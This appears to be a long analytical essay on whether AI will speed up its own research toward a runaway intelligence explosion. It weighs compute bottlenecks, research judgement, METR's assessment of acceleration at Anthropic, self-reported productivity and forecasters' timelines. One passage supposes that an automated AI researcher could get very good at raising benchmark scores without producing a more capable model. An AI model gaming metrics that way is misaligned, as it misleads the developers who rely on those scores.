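Whitfill and Wu find that if thought can easily replace computing power (ρ above 0), the usual condition that r exceeds 1 is enough for a software-only explosion. If the two are complements, an explosion can happen only if ideas get so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed team of human researchers could set it off. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, and nothing in the history of AI suggests it.

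They then tried to estimate the trade-off from the behaviour of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, run from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, that would suggest they could substitute computing power for labour. Economists express this response as the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of computing power to labour when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. In the production function, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so ρ is positive when σ is above 1.

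The baseline version of the analysis gave σ = 2.58, which corresponds to ρ = 0.61, the last column of the table, where computing power imposes no ceiling. But the leading models grew between 2014 and 2024, so researchers needed much larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power. Each of those experiments had become more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The second version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra thought without extra experiments achieves nothing.

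The two versions disagree. If the baseline were right, accounting for the size of the leading models should have made little difference, but it reversed the result. The second version also relies on worse data, so the study leaves the question almost as open as it was before. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power by company and year, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, though the two estimates may use different definitions of research. Using the wrong ratio would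 do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but no one has shown that it was.

One common reply to the compute objection is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. If runs at a thousandth of full size gave reliable answers, the same chips could test a thousand ideas instead of one. A single gain of this kind would only raise the limit that compute sets on progress, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small runs might never reach a limit.

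Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that makes this harder. Hans Gundlach and others found that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the best ideas may therefore look unimpressive in small-scale tests and prove useful only with more computing power. This pattern might not be inherent, though, because companies expected to build larger models and so had reason to look for ideas that suited them.

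The second reply is that computing power isn't fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. The two chip loops that Forethought describes could add to the supply. They would be slower than the software loop and could stall at more points, because they depend on factories and power stations. Investment may outgrow the economy that pays for it, and local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. So a compute bottleneck could prevent a runaway in software alone but still allow a slower intelligence explosion.

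In a 2026 research note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the evidence for a bottleneck in data, computing power or experiments was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's later investigation at Anthropic also found no clear bottleneck, although Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

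### Problems with no answer to check

AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a coding or mathematics problem thousands of times, and developers can train it on the successful attempts. Research also requires judgement about which problems are worth years of work and whether an odd result is an error or a discovery. If AI cannot learn this judgement, people will have to supply it and will become the bottleneck. If judgement took up a tenth of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, research would be only ten times faster.

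The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to this worry in November 2026, in passages that Noahpinion quotes. He points out that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but had since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. He argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics at which AI now excels. Both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and AI research has many easy improvements that nobody has had time to make. Its results can also be checked, so he argues that AI should go from mediocre to better than the best people within a few years, as it has elsewhere. Patel adds that automated researchers would work day and night at about ten times human speed, doing roughly 50 times as much work each week as people do.

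The comparison fits much of the daily work. An engineer who speeds up training code can measure the result at once. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems of this type. Patel is also right that confident claims about what AI cannot do have often proved wrong. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes that designing new algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

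But a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little compute, and a correct proof stays correct. Testing an idea for a better training method may take a long, expensive run, the result may depend partly on chance, and a method that works at one size may not work at another. Fifty times as much thinking does not make those runs finish sooner, and at ρ = −1 it would not even double the pace of research.

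Success is also harder to define in AI research than in proving a mathematical conjecture, because "a more capable model" can mean many things. Developers use benchmarks as a substitute, but an automated researcher could become excellent at raising the scores without producing a model that learns well in unfamiliar situations. The models that do so well at optimisation have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and companies' real work is large and growing.

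Direct evidence on judgement is thin and mixed. In one comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. That is a sign of progress on something that looks like taste, but Anthropic sells the model. In a 2025 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, though an idea that impresses experts can still fail when someone tries it. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI attempt four research projects on its own and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

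If AI turns out to be good only at tasks whose results can be checked, progress will probably speed up briefly and then slow. In a simple model by Cunningham and colleagues, training a system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by almost half. Further improvements hardly matter, because the other process uses nearly all of what remains. Some components are also close to their limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

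Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that the wider economy needs. The loop requires only the narrow kind, so progress could conceivably run away in algorithm design, mathematics and coding while staying slow in law or medicine. Differences in training data could cause this gap. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that developers can produce unlimited practice problems in mathematics and train on the answers that check out, but cannot do the same for work where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

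The judgement objection therefore doesn't rule out an explosion in AI's ability at tasks whose results a computer can check. If the objection is right, full superintelligence would be delayed until AI learned judgement or found a way to do without it. The length of the delay would depend partly on what the first explosion produced. For example, a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns as much as a person does from as few examples, which would remove much of the data problem at once.

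### Does the argument deserve belief at all?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts an earlier step in Good's version of the argument, and he treats claims about economic growth separately. He argues that it would be extraordinary for intelligence to grow ever faster over a long period, so predicting it requires very good evidence. In his view, the philosophical arguments don't provide that evidence, and there are two reasons to expect the opposite: new ideas get harder to find, and bottlenecks slow progress. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as in computer chess.

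Thorstad is right that Good and Chalmers left the growth assumption unproved, but his point about steady gains is weaker. The ECI also rises steadily, by about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective computing power, however many doublings came before. Whether that is slow depends on how much each point raises research productivity. If each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, a steady rise in the index makes research productivity grow exponentially, which is enough to sustain the loop.

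The estimates of r and of the loop's strength fall on both sides of the threshold, so they do not meet the burden of proof that Thorstad sets. But he has not shown that an explosion is impossible or must come slowly. His argument is a reason to give the singularity a low probability until the evidence improves, though people who start out less sceptical can reasonably give it a higher one.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the narrower argument that large language models, the type of system behind today's leading AI, will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his view, learning to predict text does not give a machine an adequate understanding of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. He favours systems that learn how the world works from richer sources such as video and use what they learn to predict the effects of their actions.

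Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, a machine could be clumsy with physical objects and very good at AI research, which consists largely of mathematics and code. The success of language-model systems in mathematics makes this possibility hard to dismiss. His objection is strongest against forecasts that assume today's methods will lead to superintelligence, because a new approach could take many years to find. It does not rule out a singularity based on some other kind of AI, and LeCun himself is trying to build AI that would overcome the limits he describes. The singularity might even come early if language models become good enough at research to help find a better approach.

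## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by the evaluation group METR. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the extra speed came from AI. Both conclusions are uncertain, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind them.

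### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

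The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic's models were improving around twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a computer or another model can grade.

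Including unreleased models changes the result. Their scores make it hard to maintain that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, which, as thezvi points out, one can argue from public models alone. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), these scores also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the document a developer publishes about a new model and its tests). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result depends even more on how one analyses the scores and whose models one counts.

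| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Bot Mutiny cites two possible explanations from METR for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own trend could be a better guide to real progress than the mixed one.

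### Where did the extra speed come from?

METR is confident, based on Anthropic's internal data, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already training its models with more and more compute before October 2025, and steady growth in compute produces only a steady rise in an index like the ECI. Compute would have had to start growing faster to make the line steeper.

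This answers a doubt that went back to Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that the model's high scores might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have been behind on the ECI and was catching up. The company might also have enlarged its training run by an unusual amount. The model cost about five times as much to use, which hinted that it was about five times larger. A one-off jump in size brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later, because a company can't keep repeating it.

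Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have started the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR did not think these could explain how long it had lasted. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

That 80 per cent is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure is nearer 1.7 if one applies the 80 per cent to the logarithm of the multiplier instead of to the increase.

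In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction picture, a feedback loop that adds 60 to 70 per cent to what people achieve has a strength of about 0.4, well short of the 1 needed for a runaway. A strength of 0.4 is at least twice the 0.1 to 0.2 that Naam estimated in September. The comparison is rough, because the chain-reaction picture ignores how long each improvement takes to have its effect. But it means a company can double its pace with a feedback loop that would die out if people stopped contributing.

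Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and less by working entirely on its own, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for anything likely to halt progress over the next twelve months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. It isn't confident in this result. Its understanding of these limits changed several times over eleven weeks as more detailed information came in, so it could easily have missed a bottleneck.

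### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages and could share its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for a question this important.

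Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Members of the METR team still disagree.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work. He defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster too. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

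Anthropic had a commercial incentive to overstate the acceleration, since it was about to sell shares to the public and a company whose product improves itself is attractive to investors. But METR also wrote that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), adds that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, a finding that marketing would not normally include.

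METR's conclusion is also somewhat more credible because its staff changed their minds after seeing the evidence. They had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Still, the staff's change of mind is much weaker support than the evidence itself would be if readers could see it.

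Two of METR's caveats apply even to the evidence it could publish. The AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, and the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to define, which *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes as "messy". Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like a doubling. METR also lists reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

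### What the public measures show

The public ECI has so far not shown the acceleration we would expect if AI were doubling the pace of progress across the industry. Epoch AI's figures up to 1 September 2026 put the growth of the best score at about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, at most a slight acceleration.

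The ECI did speed up earlier, with the best score rising about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more formally. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data held back from the fitting. This is a fairer test than comparing how well they fit past data, because a curve with more freedom to bend can always fit the past more closely. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

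Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People invented that method when AI gave them little help with research. Faster progress in capability therefore does not prove that there is a feedback loop, because a good human idea can also speed up progress.

METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, so it covers almost exactly the years of this earlier industry-wide speed-up. The worry that the baseline was slow is therefore right only if Anthropic in particular was slow.

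Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders. This explains the first few months well, because a company that is behind can improve quickly by using ideas that others have already proved. But it can't keep gaining this way once it reaches the front. Rodriguez says Anthropic's three newest internal models are better than any the public has seen. If so, catching up can't explain why the rise continued with those models.

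Naam also cites Garicano and Imas, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration in AI generally. But running thousands of AI agents is expensive, so part of the extra spending may have gone to the AI assistance whose effect METR was trying to estimate.

METR's time horizons might have provided a second measure, but its test has nearly run out of difficult tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 METR reported that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration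 around that time might be real or a statistical artefact. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it regards measurements beyond that as unreliable.

Some forecasters fill the gap by estimating horizons from the capability index. Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success has corresponded to a rise of about five ECI points. Todd applied this ratio to Anthropic's internal scores and estimated that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. Such an estimate can't confirm the acceleration, because it is the same index in different units. The conversion may also overestimate horizons. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a horizon of about 6 hours at 80 per cent success, but according to Naam, METR's chart shows 4 hours.

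### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how much of their research AI now does. Their definitions are narrower than the headlines suggest.

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which said in June that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged (accepted by engineers into the company's shared software) in May 2026. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

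Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure research more directly. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means a category called AL4, in which Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any error in their judgement of what counts as leading would distort the index. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't imply a huge speed-up. If people spent no time on that 26 per cent and worked at their old pace on the rest, they would get about 1.35 times as much done.

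OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still choose the research priorities. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

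The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is the most striking of these numbers, but none of them measures how much sooner the next model will arrive.

### More code is not as much more research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates that eight times as much code means more than twice as much research. Research grows less than code because researchers also read, think, plan experiments and interpret results. Kwa (2026) presents this estimate as his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

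Suppose, for simplicity, that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding would free only the half of the day once spent on it. Researchers could then do twice as much of everything, so the amount of code would at most double. An eightfold increase in code is therefore impossible unless people can partly replace other work with more code, for example by running three quick experiments where they would once have thought hard about one.

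The production function from the discussion of computing power can describe this, with coding and other work as the two inputs. Again, ρ shows how easily one can replace the other. The table assumes that researchers divide their time optimally. The first column gives the increase in useful code, excluding padding.

| Increase in useful code | Research output at ρ = 0 | Research output at ρ = −1 |
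|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

At eight times the code, the value of ρ hardly affects the result. Making ρ more negative lowers the result towards 2 but never below it, which is why Kwa could draw a firm conclusion from so little data. The result depends far more on how much of the code is useful. Kwa assumed that today's code is as good and as concise as code written before 2025, but according to The Decoder, Anthropic has said that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025. If three quarters of the extra volume is wordiness, unneeded tests or features nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, the gain shrinks from 2.8 times to about 1.7.

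One reader of Kwa's note described a related problem on his own team. The team could test product ideas faster than before but found good ones about as often, so the extra code only led to more failed ideas for each good one.

Kwa's figure is also about researchers, not progress, which depends on computing power for experiments too. His estimate and METR's doubling are therefore consistent, even though they come from different data.

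### Why people misjudge their own speed

Researchers' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model in October estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and one person's productivity gain doesn't necessarily produce an equal gain for the whole company.

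METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on software projects they had known for an average of five years. It randomly allowed AI tools on some of their 246 tasks and forbade them on the rest. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40 per cent.

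The developers had only the tools of early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The size of their misjudgement is still relevant. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast but were working at 0.84 times their normal speed, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce 12 times to 8. That would fit with a doubled pace for the company only if much of each person's extra output never reaches the finished model.

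In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, using 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the new recruits, AI cut the time for a task by an estimated 4 per cent, with a confidence interval from 15 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. METR (2026) doesn't believe this captures the full effect, because some developers found AI so useful, either in general or on particular tasks, that they kept themselves or those tasks out of an experiment that might forbid it. The true gain may therefore be much larger, and METR is changing the design.

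A randomised trial is normally the best remedy for unreliable self-reports, but this one is failing because the tools have become popular. That leaves surveys, which have their own defects. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers. METR is also sceptical of the gains of 1.4 to 2 times reported in its own survey of 349 technical workers (METR, *Featured Research*).

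### Short tasks in real work

Naam bases his case against an approaching explosion on a different kind of data. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have begun to publish how often their models succeed at tasks that employees actually give them, sorted by how long the task would take a person. OpenAI published its first figures in September, covering January to July, and a longer, more detailed series in November. Naam calculates from these figures that the models succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the tools.

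Estimates that convert the ECI into a time horizon are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than Google's. Part of this gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times.

But a fixed conversion error can't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If specialists are always ten times faster, both horizons should still double at the same rate. Naam takes this as evidence that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. Alternatively, employees may be giving the models harder and vaguer tasks as the models improve. An hour-long task in October may be less clearly defined than one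 in June, in which case success rates would stay flat even as ability rose. Naam's correction for ambiguous tasks deals with part of this, but only giving every new model the same real tasks could separate the two explanations.

Naam's data mostly don't contradict METR's finding, because the two measure different things. Naam's data concern what AI can finish on its own, while METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic mainly by assisting people. An assistant that is reliable only on short tasks can still save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher does 16-minute tasks, and explaining each one to an AI and checking the result takes 3 minutes. One time in five the AI fails and the researcher does the task by hand. The average task then takes 6.2 minutes instead of 16, so the researcher works about 2.6 times as fast. If only half of the work can be divided up like this, the gain falls to about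 1.4 times. Both figures are in the range that METR's finding requires, and the example assumes a time horizon no longer than the one Naam calculates for OpenAI.

The main disagreement is about tasks that are not well specified. METR claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks and says it is less sure about the rest. Naam's data suggest that progress on the rest is slow. But those data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's come from Anthropic, which has not published success rates in comparable detail. Naam calls this lack of detail irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

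His data are a better argument against a runaway than against the acceleration that METR found. In the example above, even an AI that never failed at 16-minute tasks would make the researcher only about five times as fast, because explaining and checking each task would still take 3 minutes. For a larger speedup, people have to hand over longer tasks and check the work less often. Benchmarks suggest that AI is quickly becoming capable of such tasks, but OpenAI's records of its own tasks do not yet show it.

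## When do forecasters expect it, and how good are their dates?

Forecasters with access to the same public evidence give dates decades apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as its middle date for AGI.

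The table adds four more sources. Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported a new estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, and Todd (2026) discusses its latest results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI's date is a target, so it has no probability.

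| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | Above 50% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | AGI | By 2028 | 65%, up from 50% | – |
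| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | – | Company target |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | 50% | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | 50% | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | 2047 | 50% | If AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 | 50% | If AGI arrives before 2100 |
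| AI Impacts, September 2026 | Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 50% | Answers date from December 2024 |

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over all parts of AI research from the best human researchers. The AI Futures Project calls its broader milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events.

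### How definitions and conditions move the dates

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median chance of that was 80 per cent. Half of 80 per cent is 40 per cent, so the panel gives AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and an even chance some years later. This is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

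The panel's definition is demanding too, since AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panelists also forecast whether most of them will agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from whether it exists. The Forecasting Research Institute has mixed up these two kinds of question before. Its *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23 per cent as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the average expert had estimated that 23 per cent of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, including some from titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name.

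The two Metaculus dates are four years apart partly because the later question includes a physical task, assembling a complicated model car. A system that could automate all of AI research but couldn't assemble the car would not meet that question's criteria.

Small changes in wording can matter even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would become fully automatable by 2116. These two outcomes are almost the same, since machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the dates are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

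A survey's forecast curve depends partly on the analyst's choices. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst then has to fit a distribution to each person's answers and decide how to combine them (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, a condition that works in the opposite direction to the panel's. For example, if the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 60 per cent without a slowdown, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 48 per cent. Someone could therefore accept the forecast and still think a SAR in 2027 is less likely than not.

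### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasoning in unusual detail, which makes it easier to criticise than a panel's median forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation that runs from today's AI to superintelligence.

The original version starts with coding, extending the trend in METR's time horizons to the length at which the forecasters guess AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. They call this AI an Automated Coder (AC), and define it as AI so capable that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The projected trend slows if companies run short of chips, money or staff, and speeds up as AI helps with the research.

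An AC makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. The forecasters call this ability research taste, which includes choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A SAR arrives when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. It follows the AC soon if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, if its taste improves quickly, and if a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't waste most of the extra coding.

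After that, AI does all the research. AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, which helps it build AI with even better taste. As with the returns to research (r), progress keeps accelerating only if this gain outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In some simulations, going from a SAR to superintelligence takes months. In others, the acceleration dies out, and superintelligence arrives only after computing power grows.

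The date of the AC depends heavily on how long a task it must handle, how fast time horizons double, and whether the doublings themselves get faster. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The table tests the first two factors by applying each combination of his old and new estimates to a plain exponential trend, starting from the 4 hours at 80 per cent success that METR's chart shows for Claude Mythos Preview. A working year is 2,000 hours.

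| Horizon an AC needs | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 36 months | 49 months |
| 3 working years | 42 months | 58 months |

Together, the two changes bring the AC forward by almost two years. The full model gives earlier dates than this table because it lets progress accelerate. Nobody has seen an AC, so nobody can measure the horizon it needs. The forecasters also admit that only some of the model's inputs are based on data.

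By August 2026 they preferred to base their forecasts on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI currently makes programmers 2 times as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an AC arrives when the speed-up reaches 20 times. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If programmers are only 1.3 times as fast today, it takes 30 months, and if they are 4 times as fast, as some Anthropic staff reported, it takes 13. This method has a clearer endpoint than the old one, but it depends on productivity estimates, which are known to be unreliable.

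### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

*AI 2027*, which the project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence, all during 2027. The title has caused confusion because its authors thought this timeline was close to the most likely one, but their median estimates were later. They reasoned that AI development could take many years longer than in the story, but only a few years less.

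Their later revisions often use different milestones. The 2025 milestone, a superhuman coder, is slightly more capable than an AC, and a SAR is much more capable than either.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
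| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. Lifland set his own date later, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. In December, the new model moved full coding automation back by about three to five years, mainly because the forecasters had revised how they modeled AI's effect on research speed before coding is fully automated and now estimated a smaller speedup. Events in the world explained little of the delay.

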